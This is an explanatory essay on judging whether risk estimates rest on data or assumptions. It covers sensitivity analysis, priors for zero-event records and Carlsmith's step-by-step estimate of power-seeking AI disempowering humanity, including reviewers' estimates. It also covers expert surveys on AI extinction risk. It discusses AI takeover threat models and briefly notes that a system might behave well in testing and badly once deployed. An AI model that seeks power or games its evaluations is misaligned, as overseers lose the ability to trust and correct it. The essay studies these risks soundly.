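*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* identifies varying one input at a time as the most common practice in the literature and argues against it geometrically. If each input's range is one side of a box, an analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time never leaves the ball that just fits inside. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of the square. With ten, it fills only 0.25% of the box, leaving 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored (Saltelli, 2016). How much that matters depends on the model. If the inputs' effects simply add up, the analyst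 can calculate the output for any combination from the one-at-a-time results.

A better test changes everything together and then works out how much each input contributed. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an input Xᵢ and a result Y, it is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The variance, Var, is the average squared distance from the mean, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when Xᵢ is fixed and everything else varies. The index is therefore the share of the variance that learning the true value of Xᵢ would remove, on average.

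If all four combinations in the table for the power companies are equally likely, the average result is 2 break-ins and the variance is 5.05. With 10 attempts, the average over both success rates is 1, and with 30 attempts it is 3. The variance of those two averages is 1, so the number of attempts has an index of 1/5.05, or about 20%. The same calculation gives an index of about 64% for the success rate. The remaining 16% comes from the interaction between the two inputs. An input's total index includes its interactions, so the total is 36% for the number of attempts and 80% for the success rate.

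The method also works for groups of inputs, as *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) notes. An analyst can therefore use the labels to put all the elicited and stipulated inputs in one group and calculate what share of the variance they produce together.

Sobol indices are easy to misuse, though. If the analyst fixes an input at a single value, its index is zero, however doubtful the value, so the indices don't show how much the estimate depends on that assumption. The shares also depend on the ranges the analyst chose and, as *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) explains, they add up to 100% only if the inputs are independent. They may not be independent if, for example, experts who expect rapid AI progress also expect weak safeguards. The shares depend on the scale of the output too. If the analyst measures break-ins by their logarithm, which treats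 every tenfold difference alike, the success rate's share rises from 64% to 88% and the interaction disappears. The logarithmic scale is often better for small probabilities.

With many inputs, analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Touzet and colleagues list it among the ways to cope with scarce data, but they also warn of "garbage in, garbage out". The simulation creates no data, so ten thousand draws based on one expert's guess provide no more evidence than the guess itself.

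### Eighty years without a disaster

Sometimes the data consist entirely of a disaster not happening. Suppose there are 80 years of records without a single case, and somebody wants the probability for next year. The standard method starts with a prior, which is the probability distribution held before taking the data into account. A common choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which acts like a memory of a earlier years with a disaster and b years without one. After n years with k disasters, the average estimate of the yearly probability is

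(a + k) / (a + b + n)

With no disasters in 80 years, this is a / (a + b + 80).

| Prior | Average before the data | Prior's weight, a + b | Average after 80 clean years | Chance of a disaster in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2 | 1/82, about 1.2% | 38% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 1 | 0.5/81, about 0.6% | 22% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1/1,080, about 0.09% | 4% |

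Beta(1, 1) treats every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 100%, and Beta(1, 999) suits someone who already thought the disaster happens about once in a thousand years.

Comparing a + b with the 80 observations shows how much each prior counts relative to the data. Beta(1, 999) has a weight of 1,000, so 80 clean years lower its average only from 0.1% to 0.093%. The other two priors have weights of 2 and 1, and the same data lower their averages from 50% to 1.2% and 0.6% respectively. By this measure, those two estimates appear to come almost entirely from the data.

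But one estimate is twice the other, even though the data are identical. The observed frequency is zero, so the data can only pull the prior estimate down towards zero. The numerator of each estimate is a, which the analyst chose. Although a light prior has little effect on how far the estimate falls, it completely determines where above zero the estimate stops.

The records do support an upper limit. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of 80 clean years is (1 − p)^80. This chance is 5% when p is about 3.7%, and smaller for any higher p. Statisticians approximate the limit with the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of observations and here gives 3.75%.

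If the yearly probability were 10%, the chance of 80 clean years would be 1 in 4,600, so the data are strong evidence against it. The chance would be 45% at a yearly probability of 1%, about 92% at 0.1%, and almost 100% at one in a million. The records can therefore hardly distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million, and a choice between those two has to be based on something else. The lower end of Walley's range for the years without nuclear weapons use was zero for the same reason. It would take about 1,000 clean years for the estimates from the Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 999) priors to come within a factor of two of each other.

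Even the upper limit assumes that the years are independent and equally dangerous, and neither assumption is quite believable for the use of nuclear weapons in war.

### Dropping an assumption

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) describes research as combining assumptions with data to reach conclusions. With the same data, only stronger assumptions can give a stronger conclusion. But his law of decreasing credibility holds that the "credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." When conflicting assumptions all fit the data, an analyst can defend one of them forever by promising to give it up once somebody proves it wrong. Assigning a prior of one in a million to the disaster with no cases comes close to doing this.

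Manski recommends starting with almost no assumptions, reporting the range of answers the data allow, and then adding assumptions one by one. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used this method early in the pandemic. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its people. Without assumptions about the other 99.5%, the share of the population that had been infected could have been nearly anything.

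They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, which was hard to dispute when most tests went to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. They also assumed that positive results were all correct and that 10% to 40% of negative results were wrong. The range for Illinois became 0.1% to 51.7%.

The top of that range depends on an assumption about how many negative results were wrong. The formula implies that about 19.5% of the people tested were positive. If 40% of the remaining 80.5% were infected too, the total is 51.7%. If at most 10% of negative results were wrong, the top would be about 28%. A range this wide can still rule out some values. In Italy, the method put deaths at no more than 8.6% of infections, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

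Manski and Daniel Nagin asked whether confining young offenders in Utah led to more reoffending than treating them outside an institution. Without assumptions about how judges choose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. If judges choose whichever sentence minimizes reoffending, the data suggest that confining everyone would increase it, but if judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk, the data suggest that confining everyone would reduce it. A reader who saw only one of these analyses could mistake its conclusion for something the data alone had shown.

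People who commission estimates often dislike ranges. Manski repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which President Lyndon Johnson tells an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." One way to produce a single number is to estimate something easier. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) complains that researchers routinely do this, and he would rather have a range for the quantity that matters. The Metaculus question about graduate exams also substituted an easier quantity for the one that mattered.

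The same exercise works on the Forecasting Research Institute panel's conditional risk figures for slow and rapid AI progress. Someone who accepts both figures but assumes nothing about how likely rapid progress is can conclude only that the risk is between 1% and 5%. Without those two figures, the range is 0 to 100%, so most of the narrowing comes from two numbers elicited from the panel.

Leamer had earlier proposed a related test, extreme bounds analysis, which tries many combinations of assumptions and reports the highest and lowest results. His example used murder rates in 44 American states in 1950. A simple analysis gave an estimate of 13 murders prevented per execution. He imagined researchers with different political views who disagreed about which other influences on murder an analysis must include. For the researcher he called the "bleeding heart", the estimates ranged from about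 26 murders prevented per execution to 12 caused. Leamer considered a conclusion fragile, and not believable, if small changes in assumptions could reverse it.

Ehrlich and Liu (1999), in *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, called extreme bounds analysis inherently flawed after applying it to well-known economic models of demand and production. The criticism has some merit, because a model that leaves out an important cause will give a wrong answer, so a wide range may only show that the test included bad models. Extreme bounds show how fragile an estimate is only if a reasonable person could defend every combination of variables included.

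This criticism doesn't affect Leamer's other point, that a larger sample reduces random error but not the error from a wrong assumption. If a room full of volunteers measures the width of a coin with rulers, adding three more rooms of volunteers will halve the calculated error, but the rulers will be no more accurate, so the researcher will need a better instrument, such as a micrometer.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

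Very small probabilities need another check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of a disaster on the supposition that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader wants is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is wrong, and one chance in a thousand of the disaster if it is. The probability that the argument is wrong and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, it would be far more likely that the report was mistaken than that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

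An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954, American physicists predicted that a nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model did not account for how one form of lithium would react. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 after one piece of software used imperial units where another was designed for metric ones.

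Nobody has a good estimate of the overall error rate for risk assessments. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which suggests that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions catch only some errors, so one in a thousand seems like a low estimate of the chance of a serious flaw.

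Their main example is a particle collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time, and calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. For the second term to stay below two in a billion, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below about one in 1.5 million.

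Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument had relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however unlikely its survival was. (For the same reason, 80 years without a disaster are weaker evidence if the disaster would have left nobody to keep records.) Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. Ord and colleagues reasonably count this as proof that experts can miss a serious flaw, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

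Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create dangerous black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a series of arguments that any such black holes would be harmless. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, known physics suggests that they would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from charged ones. If that was wrong too, black holes made by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed dense stars, but astronomers can see that these stars have survived. Ord and colleagues praise this design because a mistake in one argument does not invalidate the others.

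The published analysis gave no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said at a conference that it was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument can justify a number that small. Even if there were only one chance in a million that the physicists were wrong, the chance of disaster given their error would have to be below 10⁻³⁴ for that figure to hold.

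P(X | not A) is itself a guess, so the correction replaces a calculated figure with one that depends heavily on an assumption. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to give P(X | not A). In the one-in-a-billion example, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the corrected risk from one in a million to two in a billion.

But leaving the term out means guessing that it is zero, which is the least believable guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that even the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to rely on, and that people who can't avoid a choice have to use rough probabilities. This is a good reason to guess, but the guess may still be inaccurate.

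Ord and colleagues have a better approach, which is to start with an acceptable number of expected deaths and solve for the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Geneva collider, and the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of being wrong. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. A defender of the collider needs a reason to believe it is that low, even if nobody knows the true value.

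Correcting for a possible error in an argument raises a tiny estimate only if the event would be more likely without the argument. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob's chance of winning a lottery. The organizers may have rigged it, but there is no reason to think they rigged it for Bob, so the possibility of error leaves his odds about the same.

Most published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are large enough that doubt can move them up or down. Suppose an argument leads to an estimate of 10%, and a reader thinks it has an even chance of being sound. The reader's estimate should then be about 5% if they would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, or 15% if they would otherwise put it at 20%. Doubt changes confident dismissals by a larger factor. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million, but admits a 1% chance of being wrong and a 1% risk if they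 are, should raise their estimate to about one in 10,000.

### Data-driven, mixed or assumption-driven

The cut-offs below divide estimates into three named categories. They are conventions, and someone with a particular decision to make could reasonably change them.

| Check | Data-driven | Mixed | Assumption-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange elicited and stipulated inputs for reasonable alternatives, singly and together | The figure changes less than twofold | It changes two- to tenfold | It changes more than tenfold |
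| Calculate those inputs' joint share of the variance | Under a quarter | A quarter to three quarters | Over three quarters |
| Drop the least credible assumption and report the range | The range still answers the question | The data exclude part of the possible range | The range is nearly as wide as it was without data |

If the checks disagree, the least favourable result should decide, since an estimate can fail in any of these ways. An extrapolated input counts as data only if independent evidence supports the extrapolation, as lunar craters do for large asteroid impacts; otherwise it counts as a stipulation. For a very small probability, the reader should also compare the figure with the chance that the argument is wrong. If that possibility could plausibly add more than ten times the calculated risk, the total depends mostly on assumptions, even if every input was observed.

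Choosing a different reference class changes the car insurance estimate very little, so that estimate depends mostly on its data. The power company estimate depends mostly on its assumptions, because it varies by a factor of 19 across the experts' range for the success rate alone.

The same records can support both data-driven and assumption-driven claims. If 80 years pass without an event, and the years are independent and equally dangerous, the claim that the risk is below about 4% a year is data-driven. The claim that it is about 0.09% a year is assumption-driven, because another reasonable prior gives a figure 13 times as high.

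## Checking an estimate built by multiplying steps

A common way to estimate the risk of something that has never happened is to list the steps that would lead to it, give each one a probability and multiply. The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that by 2070 people will permanently lose power to AI systems they no longer control, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. By that he means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, whether or not people survive.

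His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

| Step, supposing the earlier ones have happened | Probability | Product so far |
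|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
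| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying conditional probabilities is exact. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and the pattern continues for six. The rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, but it does require the estimator to answer the conditional questions and not easier ones.

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% without giving new values for the steps, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. Doubling either the 40% for humanity losing power or the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems could have produced the increase, but each change would mean he had learned something quite different.

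Raising every step by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, while lowering every step by ten points gives 1.6%. The two results differ nearly eightfold, yet few people could explain why a step deserves 40% rather than 30% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged about fortyfold, from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The estimate is assumption-driven, because all six inputs are one person's judgements and changing them changes the result this much. Carlsmith acknowledges this and calls the estimate "highly-unstable".

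The first step is the easiest to update. He invited readers to substitute their own forecasts of AI progress, and a reader in 2026 has five more years of evidence. Someone who now treats that step as certain and leaves the others unchanged gets 7.9%.

### The same total for opposite reasons

Open Philanthropy invited reviewers to give their own values for each step. Twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of nearly four million, with a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was not among the twelve, chose his own values before looking at Carlsmith's. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then about 4% after deciding he had set the fourth step too low.

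The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate. The table compares his answers with those of the philosopher David Wallace, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| Step | Thorstad | Wallace | Engineer | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 75% | 10% | 90% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 20% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder | 0.1% | 30% | 80% | 75% |
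| $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 98% | no answer | 70% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 0.00002% | 2% | 2% | 65% |

Thorstad's probability that safe systems are much harder to build is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his probability that humanity loses power is 80 times lower. The other four probabilities together account for about a sevenfold difference, so anyone trying to settle the disagreement can start with the first two.

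Wallace and the engineer both estimated the risk at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but would almost certainly do enormous damage if the earlier steps happened. The engineer expected the systems to arrive and people to prevent most of the damage. Comparing only their totals would have hidden this disagreement. If APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070, Wallace's answers would imply a risk of about 17%, while the engineer's would rise only to 2.5%.

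### Steps that move together

Many people who multiply steps treat them as independent. titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. But whatever carried Trump through one stage was likely to help him in the next. If surviving the first stage had raised his chance at every later one to 80%, the estimate would have been 16%.

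An estimator who makes this mistake gives a later step the same probability whether or not the earlier steps have happened. A reader can look for an explanation of how the earlier steps changed the later step's probability. Carlsmith gives one for the fourth step, saying that serious failures become much more likely once people are building systems that are tempting to deploy but unsafe.

Dependence between steps can also lower the estimate. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, so an early failure could make a later one less likely.

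### Routes missing from the list

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of one route to disaster, and other routes can only raise the total. Carlsmith mentions some that his steps exclude, such as that people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". He doesn't count disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

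Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between the risks from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, harmful human use, failures within organisations and competition between developers. They argue that no single multiplication fits all of these risks, because different factors matter for each. Some centre on a system that acts on its own, for example, but people can do severe harm with one that has little autonomy.

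Combining the routes takes another assumption. Suppose there are four, each with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

If all four depend on the same safeguard and always happen together, the chance is only 5%. Here, assuming independence makes the risk look larger, whereas in Silver's calculation it made Trump's chances look smaller.

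A reader can spot missing routes to an outcome by comparing the event in the headline with the event in the steps. The 5% estimate is for a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI by 2070, so quoting it as the chance of any AI catastrophe leaves out the other kinds.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

An estimator can also ask the right conditional questions but give probabilities that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. To answer the fifth question in Carlsmith's list, an estimator has to imagine a world in which power-seeking systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage, despite any earlier warnings. They can easily give a probability that suits the present world instead.

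People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. An estimator who never gives a step a probability above 90% will give a ten-step argument at most 35% and a twenty-step argument at most 12%, even if every step is almost certain.

The number of steps is a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers a closely related argument but has separate claims for AI systems developing the wrong goals and for those systems seeking power. Carlsmith checked whether the number mattered by cutting his argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admits this check is weak, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

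Comparing the product of the steps with an overall answer is more informative. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives both for a group of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on past questions. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, gives both for 42 members of online communities interested in AI. That survey assumed that somebody had already invented artificial general intelligence, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

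| Who answered | Product of the steps | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% |
| 42 survey respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| The 14 of them who called themselves experts | 29.6% | 39.1% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |

The overall answer is higher than the product of the steps every time, which is what the fallacy would produce. But the superforecasters' gap may come partly from multiplying the group's medians, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products. The gaps also don't show which number is closer to the truth.

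Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher and one of the twelve reviewers, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5% but considered that number much too low. He thought the argument was the wrong way round, because survival needs many things to go right. But listing the steps to survival reverses the bias. If survival takes six successes and a cautious estimator gives each an 80% chance, the estimate is 26% for survival and 74% for disaster.

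### What an undivided guess hides

In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. Someone who puts the risk at 20% has still judged whether people could stop a misbehaving system, but nobody else can see that judgement. titotal makes a similar point about elections. Trump did win the nomination, but forecasters who ignored the stages a candidate must get through would have overrated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, whose popularity didn't last.

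This is a good reply to anyone who treats the fallacy as a reason to stop breaking estimates into steps. Some disasters do require many things to happen, so a critic should name the step whose probability is too low and say why. But the reply doesn't show that the multiplied estimate is right. An estimator can make both kinds of estimate, and a large gap between them means at least one needs more work.

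### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used the survey answers in a simulation. For each of six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers. It repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to argue that the apparent absence of aliens is not surprising.

The average result was 1.6%, and about 51% of the results were below 3%. The essay concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 3%. About 5% of the results were 50% or higher.

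Low answers lower a product more than high answers raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Replacing one of them with 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, but replacing one with 100% raises it only to 7.8%. If one respondent in ten gives a very low answer to each question, nearly half of the simulations will include at least one such answer among their six draws.

This explains why so many results were low, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as the overall risk. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. When the steps vary independently, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so being unsure about the steps doesn't lower the mean.

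The 1.6% is a geometric mean calculated from odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). In the two-step example, the same method gives about 12.5%, although disaster would happen in a quarter of cases. There is some evidence that this average works well for combining different people's forecasts of the same event. But the essay treats the results as possible worlds, and for those the overall probability is the ordinary mean, which was about 9.6% in the simulations. It can't be 1.6% on the essay's own figures, because the 5% of possible worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points by themselves.

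Mixing different people's answers also lowered the result. If one person answers 20% to all six questions and another answers 90%, multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of about 27%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, 63 of the 64 possible combinations contain at least one 20%, and the mean falls to 2.8%. Real respondents are less extreme, but some are consistently more pessimistic than others. In an exchange with readers, the essay's author reported that keeping each person's answers together raised the ordinary mean to about 17% and the geometric mean to 2.3%.

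Another weakness of the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is that it treats disagreement among 42 people as a distribution of possible worlds. A respondent who answers 50% might think that the outcome is a coin toss, or that the problem is either very easy or hopeless, and we can't tell which from the survey. The essay's advice to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low doesn't depend on this claim, because it makes sense for anyone who thinks both are possible.

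### Reactors and space shuttles

Engineers have estimated risks by multiplying the probabilities of steps for decades, and data later became available to check some of their estimates. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, traced how pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could fail in sequence, and combined their failure rates. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

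The analysts had trouble with failures that share a cause. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 attempts will both fail once in a million if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if whatever stops one always stops the other. When the analysts didn't know how closely two failures were linked, they sometimes compromised between these two assumptions by taking the geometric mean of the results, about 1 in 32,000 here, without any measurement to support it.

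In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group couldn't say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

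US commercial plants had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was only about 2.5%, so the fact that one had happened made the study look far too optimistic. Those plants have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years without another core melt, and at the same rate the chance of at least one over that time was about 22%. The record suggests, but doesn't prove, that the true rate was higher than the study's figure, so the review group was right to be unsure. The study's list of routes to a core melt proved more reliable than its total rate. It had drawn attention to small leaks and operator error, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved a valve that stuck open and operators who misread what was happening.

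When the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He later recalled a report that put the chance of a particular engine pipe bursting at 1 in 10 million. He concluded that somebody had chosen the figures for the parts to produce the desired total.

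NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of losing at least two would have been about 39%. If the chance had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, that probability would have been about one in a million.

### Which steps AI researchers can check

Engineers could correct these estimates because many of the steps happen often, even though the disaster is rare. Pumps and valves fail in ordinary service, and plant operators test them regularly. After the 1978 review, the US regulator began to study precursors, events in which a reactor went part of the way towards core damage. When a disaster did happen, people survived to investigate its causes.

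AI researchers can do something similar for the early steps in Carlsmith's argument. Anyone can see whether companies are building systems that make and carry out plans, and researchers can test whether those systems seek power in unintended ways. If such systems did $1 trillion of damage, there would be plenty of evidence, though investigators might argue about the cause. These tests are less dependable than tests of a pump, because an AI system might behave well during testing and badly once people deploy it. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole sequence.

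The last two steps have no such equivalent. Humanity can permanently lose power only once, and afterwards it would be too late to use a better estimate. Whether that loss would be an existential catastrophe is largely a question of values. The superforecasters put that step at 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. He says one reason he doesn't defer to them is that the question is philosophical.

Thorstad gave the fifth step a probability of 0.5%, and Kokotajlo gave it 95%. Even if evidence fixed every other step at Carlsmith's values, the total would be 0.06% using Thorstad's estimate and 12% using Kokotajlo's.

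## Checking a survey or panel of experts

A survey draws on many people's judgement, so the estimate doesn't depend on one person's mood or blind spots. But it adds assumptions about who counts as an expert, whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't, and whether everyone understood the question the same way.

In the best-known survey on AI risk, the research group AI Impacts questioned AI researchers in October 2023 and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median probability of 5% or 10% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, depending on how the question was worded.

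Those answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads it, still described the results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to be public yet. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A person could favour that policy whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or at 50%, so this result can't replace the 2023 estimates. It also doesn't establish a trend from 2023, when about 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, because the questions were different.

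### Choosing the experts

AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. This is a good way to choose respondents, because outsiders can check the list and the organizers can't favour people whose opinions they already know. But the people it selects are experts in building AI, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they have no known skill at forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, and someone who expects AI to end in disaster may well choose another career.

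The University of Queensland and MIT recruited differently for their 2025 study of 24 AI risks. They found 272 experts through their own database, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Candidates needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, so many had already chosen to work on the dangers of AI. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The organizers warn that people may be especially worried about their own subject.

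Two surveys from early 2026 sampled groups that were even more concerned. In February, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. In March, Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience, in which the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range.

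The choice of respondents alone can create large differences in survey results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 experts how far they agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap covers nearly half the scale, and wording can't explain it because every group answered the same question. Its size is uncertain, though, because only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers and most of those came from a single fellowship programme.

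### The people who didn't reply

AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 15% of them responded. That rate is normal for a survey of this size, but it doesn't make the respondents representative. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have given different answers if they had.

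Manski's method of dropping assumptions shows how much nonresponse could affect a survey's result. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If we assume nothing about the 85% who didn't reply, the share among all the researchers contacted could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

The median could also be badly wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 200 worried ones would put the risk at 25% and the other 800 would put it at 1%. The true median is 1%. If 90 of the worried researchers reply and only 60 of the others do, the response rate is 15% and the survey's median is 25%. For these numbers to occur, the worried researchers would have to be six times as likely to reply as the others.

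AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, gives several reasons to doubt that anything so extreme happened. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The organizers offered $50 to everyone, including people with no interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. The response rates that Grace could measure differed by much less than a factor of six. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate, and people whose first degree was from Asia at about 84%. This second group gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have made the result too low.

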